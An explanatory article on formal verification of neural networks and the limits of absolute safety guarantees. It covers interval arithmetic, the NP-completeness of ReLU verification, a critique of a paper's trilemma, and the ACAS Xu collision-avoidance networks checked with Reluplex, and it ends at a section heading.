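# The limits of absolute safety guarantees for large neural networks

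## What a safety guarantee for a neural network says

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. It borrows its methods from program verification, which proves similar things about ordinary software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes an early example from 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. He proved a small fact about each instruction, then combined these facts into a proof about the whole routine. Proofs about neural networks still work in roughly the same way. People want them because engineers are putting networks into aircraft, cars and medical diagnosis, and because a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer.

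An absolute guarantee is a proof that holds for every case in a stated set. It usually covers only the *model*, which is the trained network treated as a function from inputs to outputs. The *system* includes the model and its sensors, software, hardware, fallbacks, operators and surroundings. Accidents involve the whole system, so a proof about the model is at most one part of an argument that the system is safe.

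### A network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns another list of numbers. It computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most verification research assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One layer computes ReLU(Wz + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and the whole network f applies such layers one after another. Verification starts after training has set W and b, which then stay fixed.

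In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a ReLU active when its sum is positive and inactive when the sum is negative. Once the state of every unit is known, the network's whole calculation reduces to a single linear formula. A ReLU network is thus made up of linear pieces, which makes it unusually well suited to exact reasoning, but the number of pieces makes that reasoning difficult.

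Two tiny networks from Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) show that a network can look right on several inputs and still be wrong on others. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger, so the network returns the maximum of its two inputs. The second network has the same layout but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, of the kind training tends to produce. It comes close to the maximum on three pairs of positive inputs, returning 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). On (−5, −3), however, all three of its hidden units are inactive, so it returns a constant, 0.07, when the maximum is −3.

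### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every guarantee in this field has the same form:

> for every x in X, the property P holds of f(x).

The input set X and the property P together make up the *specification*. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as an implication: if x is in X, then f(x) is in a set Y of acceptable outputs. For a network that drives a factory robot, X might contain every sensor reading the robot could receive and Y every speed below a limit. An input in X that breaks the property is a *counterexample*. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside X. If X held only positive numbers, for example, a guarantee for the second network above wouldn't cover negative ones.

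Researchers study *local robustness* more than any other property. Here X is the set of all inputs within a small distance of one input, often a photograph, and P requires the classifier to give them all the same label. The property is popular partly because it is easy to write down. Albarghouthi and Bollig both point out that nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat, and that a neural network would hardly be needed if someone could. The specification therefore has to be narrower than "the classifier is right", and a very inaccurate network can sometimes meet it. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust around every input.

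A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. In practice, it searches for a counterexample (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the network satisfies the specification. It may instead find one, or return "unknown".

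A verifier is *sound* if it returns "proved" only when the property really holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a genuine counterexample. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes these properties as no false positives and no false negatives, respectively. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is limited in practice because users set time limits, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives them no more than an incomplete one would.

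*Coverage* is the share of inputs the system will receive in use that lie inside X. It depends on the specification and on the world, and no verifier can provide it. For example, a proof that a traffic-sign classifier tolerates tiny pixel changes to a thousand photographs does not extend to a sign in fog unless X includes foggy images. *Scalability* is whether the method finishes in usable time and memory as networks and inputs grow. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain difficult to verify.

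Some papers include coverage in their definition of "completeness". *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines a complete procedure as one that rejects no acceptable network and whose certificate holds over the full input domain. By that definition, a verifier that settles every question about a bounded set of inputs is still incomplete, although it is complete in the standard sense, which does not depend on coverage.

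### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

At most one hidden unit is above zero for any input, and that unit then equals the absolute value of x₁ + x₂. So y = |x₁ + x₂|, which ranges from 0 to 2. A person can see this at a glance, but a verifier has to work from the weights alone.

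Suppose the property is y ≤ 3, which is true. The method that needs the least computation to try to prove it is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Two ranges are added by adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, and a ReLU is applied to each end. Here x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so h₁ lies in [0, 2]. The sum −x₁ − x₂ also lies in [−2, 2], so h₂ lies in [0, 2]. Adding the ranges for h₁ and h₂ gives [0, 4] for y. This range includes values above 3, so the verifier must return "unknown".

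Returning "false" would be wrong, because no input makes y equal to 4. h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when both are −1. Interval arithmetic keeps only the two ends of each range and discards the relationship between h₁ and h₂. The result is still sound, since the computed range always contains the true one, and it proves weaker properties such as y ≤ 5. This kind of outer approximation of the network's possible outputs is called a *relaxation*. It is quick to compute but sometimes too loose to be useful.

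This loss is known as the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a made-up network for an unmanned aircraft. The inputs are the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of its approach, between 1 and 5. The output is a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22, but the output could reach 22 only if one hidden unit received distance 6 and angle 5 while its neighbour received distance 4 and angle 1. Both units always receive the same inputs, so this cannot happen, and the output's true range is 6 to 16.

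Interval arithmetic can give a tighter or looser bound for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. The formula 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) also equals |x₁ + x₂|, but interval arithmetic puts it in [−2, 6]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that any continuous function on a closed, bounded input set can be approximated as closely as one likes by a ReLU network on which interval arithmetic is nearly exact. A loose bound is therefore due to the network rather than the function itself, although the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find a network with a tight bound.

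Returning to y ≤ 3, a verifier can get past the "unknown" by *case splitting*. It considers the inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 separately:

| Quantity | No split | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [−2, 0] |
| h₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 0 |
| h₂ | [0, 2] | 0 | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

In each case one hidden unit must be zero, and y is at most 2. The two cases together cover every input, which proves that y ≤ 3. When the verifier reaches h₂, it must still apply the case's assumption about x₁ + x₂. Separate ranges for x₁ and x₂ cannot express that assumption, so verifiers that split this way keep it as a linear constraint.

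Another option is to split the input ranges. With x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ still in [−1, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so one split is just enough. In Wang and colleagues' aircraft example, halving the range of angles lowers the bound from 22 to 20, which is exactly the limit. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of every input in a network with 3,072 inputs would create 2^3072 boxes.

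If the property is instead y ≤ 1, it is false because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once, whereas a proof that a property holds must account for every input in X.

Accounting for these states is why verification can take so much computation. A unit whose range lies wholly on one side of zero needs no split, because its state is already decided. If k units remain undecided, there can be up to 2^k combinations of states to consider. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues report that the naive approach of encoding each ReLU as an either-or choice does grow this way in practice, so it handles only very small networks. But 2^k is an upper limit, and fewer combinations may matter. The example above has two undecided units and so four combinations, but both units can be on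 the boundary between active and inactive only when x₁ + x₂ is exactly zero, which leaves two cases that matter. Much of the skill in building a verifier lies in discarding combinations early or finding tighter relaxations that leave fewer units undecided.

In principle, exact answers are always available. Bollig shows how to turn any ReLU network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, the logic of sums and inequalities over the real numbers. An algorithm exists for this logic that always stops with the correct answer, but it may take too long to run.

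### Why testing cannot stand in for proof

If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them can prove that it has no bugs. A network with two inputs of 256 levels each has 65,536 possible combinations, and a laptop can test them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, though the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he allowed this exception in the same text.

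An image has too many possible variants to test one by one, even if the changes are too small to see. A tiny colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one level out of 256, this single image has about 3^3072 variants, or roughly 10^1466. (The count is slightly lower if some values are already at the end of the scale.) A machine that had tested a billion billion variants every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

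Testing a random sample is feasible, but it only shows how the classifier behaves on typical inputs. If one image in 10^100 of the neighbourhood fools the classifier, there are more than 10^1300 such images, yet a random sample will almost certainly not contain one. Researchers therefore use directed searches, called attacks, which follow the slope of the network's output toward a wrong answer and find counterexamples that random sampling misses. However, a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that this inference confuses a heuristic search with a statement about all inputs.

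Soundness is a mathematical property of an algorithm, and the program that implements the algorithm can still contain mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems, SoundnessBench, in which the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. Every property in the set is false, so a verifier that returns "proved" on any of them very likely has a bug. The benchmark exists because, on other hard problems, when no tool could find a counterexample, there was no way to tell whether a claimed proof was correct.

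Interval arithmetic avoids the counting problem because it doesn't check images individually. It starts with 3,072 ranges instead of 3,072 numbers and carries them through the network in one pass, which takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary run. Those ranges contain all 10^1466 images, as well as every fractional value between the levels. However, the resulting bounds have the same looseness that made y ≤ 3 unprovable, and this looseness generally grows with the depth of the network.

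### The three-way trade-off

It is very hard to give a strong guarantee that rests on few assumptions and applies to a large network. To make the task easier, one can weaken the claim by accepting high probability instead of certainty, or by accepting "unknown" as a frequent answer. One can also assume more, by shrinking X or supposing that the hardware computes exactly what the mathematics describes, or use a smaller network.

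Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The first part of the argument is about computation. It rests on the theorem that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on all of them is very unlikely to exist. The second part is about information. Agarwal reasons that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two networks can agree on all of those and still differ elsewhere. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 below it, and counts as acceptable if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers except on inputs between the two, though only the first is acceptable.

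This argument is correct for testing, but a verifier can read the weights, and one that reads the number 0.04 can settle the question without running the classifier. In the worked example, a single pass of interval arithmetic also bounded y on infinitely many inputs. The information barrier applies only to someone who can query a model but not read its weights, so the case against a perfect verifier has to rest on the computational part alone.

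Agarwal also reports a small experiment in which a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units learned to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic could certify boxes covering up to 49% of that square, but was inconclusive from 64% upward. Loose intervals are enough to explain this shortfall, which Agarwal takes as confirmation of the theory. The 32 units correspond to 32 straight lines that cut the input plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could quickly settle the question by checking each piece. It might find that the property is false somewhere, since the network was right on only 95% of the points in a test grid. The failed interval bounds don't show whether the property is false or the bounds are too loose to prove it.

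The evidence for the trade-off varies in strength. The theorem about exact checking concerns the worst network anyone could construct, and narrower theorems each cover one kind of relaxation, network or guarantee. The rest of the evidence is what verifiers have managed so far, such as their difficulty beyond a few million neurons, and better algorithms could change that. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal in arguing that general guarantees are out of reach, but even it grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. An engineer usually has one network and one specification, and no hardness theorem establishes in advance whether that particular pair will be difficult.

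## A logic puzzle written as a network, and why exact checking is hard

The proof that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete works by writing a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", each joining three variables, any of which may be negated, with "or". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Testing one choice takes a single pass through the list, but finding one that works can take far longer, because 100 variables allow 2^100 choices, about 10^30, and no known method is fast on every list.

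VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes a benchmark of these puzzles in network form, called SAT ReLU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed to test verifiers for bugs. It contains 50 random formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Because the right answers are known in advance, a wrong verdict must come from a fault in the verifier.

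### Building the network by hand

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let each variable be an input that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Not-b then becomes 1 − b. The clause "a or not-b or c" is true when a + (1 − b) + c is at least 1, so a single hidden unit can measure by how much an input violates it:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and 0 for the other seven combinations. A small puzzle with three clauses needs three such units:

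- a or not-b or c: ReLU(b − a − c)
- not-a or b or c: ReLU(a − b − c)
- not-a or not-b or not-c: ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

The first output of the network, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these violations. It reaches 1 only when there are none.

This is not enough, because the inputs can be fractions. If every input is ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so no clause is violated, even in a 3-SAT formula with no solution. The network therefore needs a second part that detects fractions. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals min(x, 1 − x), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all the variables. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

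| a, b, c | y₁ | y₂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | The first clause is false |
| 0, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The first clause falls short and two inputs are fractions |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1.5 | No violation, but every input is a fraction |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | A solution |

Since x is never negative, it can be written as ReLU(x), so each variable takes two hidden units and each clause takes one. This network has nine hidden units, and the same rule gives the number in each benchmark network.

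A verifier can now check the property "no input produces y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0". For the three-clause puzzle the property is false, and the counterexample (0, 0, 1) is a solution to the puzzle. If we add the other five clauses that use a, b and c once each, the clauses rule out all eight combinations. The property is then true, and a proof of it shows that the puzzle has no solution. Writing the network takes little longer than writing the formula, so a verifier that was sound, complete and always fast would solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

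### What NP-completeness does and does not rule out

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a solution. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

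The network construction shows that searching for a counterexample is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, because a list of which hidden units are active at the counterexample serves as a certificate. Once those states are fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty comes entirely from the on/off states, since, as Bollig points out, the whole question is a linear program for a network with no ReLUs.

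Proving a property is the complement of finding a counterexample, and it is complete for coNP, the class complementary to NP. A false property always has a short refutation, but a true one may have no short proof. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers expect, then in any proof format there are true properties of networks whose shortest proofs are impractically long. VNN-COMP has a similar imbalance. Its rules require a tool to submit any counterexample it finds, so that the organisers can run the network on it. There is no such check when a tool reports that a property is proved, and Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

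Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness theorem in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in both the proof that the problem is hard and the proof that it belongs to NP, and showed that a single hidden layer is enough to make it hard. Bollig's lecture notes follow their version, which tests whether an input r is 0 or 1 using ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5. This expression is zero only at those two values, so the inputs don't need to be bounded. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and only one output, for any threshold on that output and any input set that contains an open region.

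These results don't rule out that P equals NP, in which case a polynomial-time verifier would exist. Yam News still listed P versus NP as unsolved in a November 2026 report on the Millennium Prize problems, and most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. Even if they are equal, the verifier might be too slow to be useful, since a running time that grows as the hundredth power of the network's size is still polynomial.

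If P and NP differ, the theorem rules out only an algorithm that gives the exact answer in polynomial time for every ReLU network and every linear specification. An algorithm could still be fast on nearly all the networks people build. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard any single network is to check, because hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of cases.

### Which networks are hard

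The SAT ReLU benchmark shows that ordinary cases can be much easier than the worst case. Its networks have up to 100 inputs and 700 hidden units, yet four of the thirteen tools entered in 2026 settled all 100 formulas. Random formulas of this size are also easy for programs written specifically for SAT.

Counting linear pieces does not identify the hard cases either. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀), with every input between −1 and 1, has 2^100 linear pieces, but interval arithmetic finds its exact range, 0 to 100, in one pass. A network can also be made harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool described by Ladner and colleagues, does this by turning units whose state was already decided into undecided ones. Someone who wanted to frustrate a verifier could do the same.

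One might hope that the hard networks are freaks, and that a slight random change to their weights would make them easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues against this, and the puzzle network shows why small changes don't help. Combine its two outputs into one:

y = y₁ − M·y₂

Here M is the largest number of clauses in which any one variable appears. If the formula has a solution, y equals 1 there; otherwise, y is never above 0. When there is no solution, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves at least one clause false, so the total violation after rounding is at least 1. Rounding adds at most M·y₂ to the total violation, and the definition of y already subtracts that amount.

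The maximum of y is therefore either exactly 1 or at most 0, so a verifier only has to determine whether y can exceed ½. Noise that shifts y by less than ½ cannot change the answer. The allowable noise shrinks as the network grows, but only as a fixed power of its size. A verifier that ran fast on most of the noisy copies would still give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT.

The number of inputs matters much more. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The boundaries cut the input space into pieces, and on each piece the network is linear. With n units and d inputs, the number of pieces grows roughly as n^d. For 1,000 hidden units the maximum is:

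| Inputs | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 5 | about 8 × 10^12 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 or more | 2^1000, about 10^301 |

A verifier can solve a linear program on each piece. If the number of inputs is fixed, this takes polynomial time, and with two inputs it is practical on a laptop. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks have a special "two-level lattice" structure for which fast algorithms exist.

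Researchers in parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on one feature of a problem, have asked whether d has to appear in the exponent of n. A running time of 2^d · n² would be far better than n^d. With 10 inputs and 1,000 units, it would mean about 10^9 steps instead of 10^30. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that such an improvement is unlikely, and that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method as far as the number of inputs is concerned. The proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to the paper, a general way around the problem is also doubtful, because it would require assuming that a network has few linear pieces and that they are easy to list, and it is unclear whether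 networks trained on real data are like that.

The number of undecided units is a more favourable measure, because k such units allow at most 2^k combinations, however many inputs there are. An image classifier with thousands of inputs can therefore be easy to check on a neighbourhood small enough that nearly every unit stays in one state. The worst-case theorems apply to such classifiers only when the neighbourhood is large enough to leave many units undecided.

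### Testing the trilemma

Agarwal's trilemma is that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness alone, provided that P and NP differ. The paper's second barrier, which is based on information, affects only someone who can query a model but not read its weights, such as an outside auditor using its public interface. This is because the proof gives the procedure only answers to queries, although Agarwal's definitions give it the network itself.

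Agarwal also argues that this barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but this is wrong when the verifier has access to the network's weights. Searching for a counterexample is an NP problem, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would exist, giving a sound, complete and tractable verifier for every linear property of every ReLU network. It would also work on infinite input sets, because a linear program can cover an unbounded region as easily as a bounded one.

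Agarwal's example of a classifier that is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05 is weak even for a verifier who can only send queries. The verifier knows the specification, so they can query the classifier at 0.05, where classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers. A classifier that returns 1 there is acceptable, and one that returns 0 is unacceptable unless its threshold is exactly 0.05.

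Agarwal also shows that with n queries, a range of acceptable classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide must be wrongly rejected. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, this range is 0.05 wide and includes every acceptable threshold above zero. But the proof chooses the limit after the queries are fixed, placing it in the middle of the widest gap between them. With a tenth query at 0.05, only the classifier at the very end of the range would still be wrongly rejected.

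There are real lower bounds on how many queries a check needs. Suppose a network with one input between 0 and 1 returns 0 everywhere, except perhaps on an arbitrarily narrow spike at an unknown place. Any n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide that could contain the spike, so no finite number of queries can rule it out.

Even this barrier holds only if we know nothing else about the network. Suppose its output changes by at most 10 per unit change in its input, and the property is that the output is never negative. If a query returns at least 0.1, the output cannot be negative anywhere within 0.01 of that point. Fifty evenly spaced queries that all return at least 0.1 then prove the property for the whole interval, which contains infinitely many inputs. The number of queries rises steeply with the number of input variables, and with ten variables the same grid has 50^10 points, or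 about 10^17. This method also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which is usually derived from the weights.

Agarwal's practical advice is sounder than the second theorem. Agarwal says a safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's 2023 statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, and the figure puts no bound on the model's behaviour with other prompts.

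### Rice's theorem and finite machines

A further part of Agarwal's first theorem applies to networks that can simulate any computer program. It uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice considered properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. He proved that for any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

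No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "attack". Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its output switched off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if M finishes, so an algorithm that could always check for the word could also determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

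This construction must allow a computation of unlimited length before the word appears. A feed-forward network cannot do this, because it always stops after a fixed number of steps. A language model with a limited context window and finite numerical precision can receive only finitely many prompts. If its responses are also limited in length, running it on every prompt would settle any question about its answers. Although this is infeasible in practice, it makes such questions decidable. Agarwal accepts this in a remark and relies on NP-hardness for deployed language models. Rice's theorem applies only to idealised transformers, such as those with unlimited memory.

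Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal list of numbers after each. Bollig's lecture notes show that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence pushes its output to ½ or more. The proof needs sequences of any length and numbers of unlimited precision, because it stores the symbols read so far as the digits of an exact fraction that gets longer with every symbol. If the network instead keeps 100 numbers of 16 bits each, it has at most 2^1600 (about 10^481) internal states. An algorithm could in principle explore them all, so fixing the precision makes the question decidable, but there are far too many states for exhaustive search in practice.

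Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only methods that work for every program. People regularly prove individual programs correct, as Turing did with his factorial routine, and they can design a program so that the proof is easy.

### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a broader limit in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope in Symbolic and Generative AI* (2025). Floridi suggests that an AI system can offer provably error-free output only if its domain is narrow and structured in advance. In his view, a system with rich, varied input and rich output carries some risk of error that no engineering can remove. He expresses this as an inequality under which certainty and scope cannot both be maximal.

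Floridi presents this as a conjecture for others to prove or refute. The inequality is about whether a system of wide scope can be free of error at all, however much computing power is available to check it. The NP-completeness results are instead about how long it takes to check a network, and they allow for a network that is correct on every input but very hard to verify.

Whether the conjecture is true depends heavily on how scope is measured. A sorting program is provably correct on infinitely many lists, so scope cannot simply mean the number of possible inputs. Floridi has in mind something closer to the variety of the data, and by that measure sorting is a narrow task. The conjecture is most plausible for tasks such as recognising cats in photographs, but certainty is already out of reach there for the simpler reason that nobody can write down the property to be proved.

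## Aircraft collision avoidance, where verified networks sit in a system that can still fail

Engineers can write down at least some of the properties they want from an aircraft collision avoidance system. Large airliners already carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS X scored every possible instruction in every situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the ACAS Xu table thinned by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

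Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Their early prototype needs less than 3 MB, and it became one of the most used test cases in neural network verification. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two more quantities determine which network to run: the previous instruction, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, which the designers rounded to nine values. That makes 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50.

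Each network scores five possible instructions, called advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with their verifier, Reluplex. Four of the ten show the range (1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h):

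| Property | Input set | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, own speed at least 1,145 | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks in 110 hours altogether, unfinished for 4 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960 | Anything except "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in 8 hours altogether |
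| 7 | Every distance, direction and speed in the operating range, with a large vertical separation | No strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, intruder behind on a nearly parallel course, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested, after 11 hours |

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with a trial value for every variable and repairs broken constraints one at a time. It cannot handle a ReLU directly because a ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each unit two variables, b for the sum before the ReLU and f for the value after it. The relation f = ReLU(b) is then the only nonlinear constraint for each unit. Reluplex can leave this relation broken and repair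 it later, as simplex does with a variable that is out of range.

Their example is a network with one input x and output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. In slightly simplified form, the search goes as follows:

| Repair | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
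| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the search reached it without considering any unit's on and off states separately. Sometimes repairing one constraint keeps breaking another. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on whether that unit is active only when the count reaches five. This is called lazy splitting.

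After each split, Reluplex recalculates the range of every variable, much as interval arithmetic does. The new ranges often fix the state of other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to decide all the rest. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the case is impossible and the search backtracks. Reluplex proves the property when it has shown every case to be impossible.

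For property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network on average, whereas 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states.

### Why five inputs make complete checking possible

Exact checking is NP-complete in general, but having few inputs limits the number of linear pieces a network can have. With five inputs, one layer of 50 units can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and the next layer can divide each of those into at most 2.4 million again. Over six layers the limit is about 2 × 10^38, far below the 2^300 combinations of unit states. Real networks have far fewer pieces than the limit, and most of those pieces lie outside any one property's input set.

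Splitting the input ranges is also practical, since halving all five gives only 32 boxes. Proof time still depends heavily on the size of the input set. When Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around one point, the proof took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition turned the ten properties into 186 separate questions, because it checked the first four on all 45 networks. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some had never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than 3 seconds per network for property 1, which had taken Reluplex more than two and a half hours on average. Part of the speedup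 comes from running the leading tools on graphics processors.

A network that violates one of these properties is not necessarily dangerous. Of the 47 failures, 39 concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. Katz and colleagues had already found that most of the networks violate this property, and these violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Another six failures come from three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of properties 3 and 4 and that apply when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more. By elimination, the last two failures are of property 7, which Reluplex could not finish checking, and property 8.

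The two sets of results differ on one network. Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the 2026 tools found counterexamples on only 34 and proved the property for the other two. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee its soundness because of rounding errors.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

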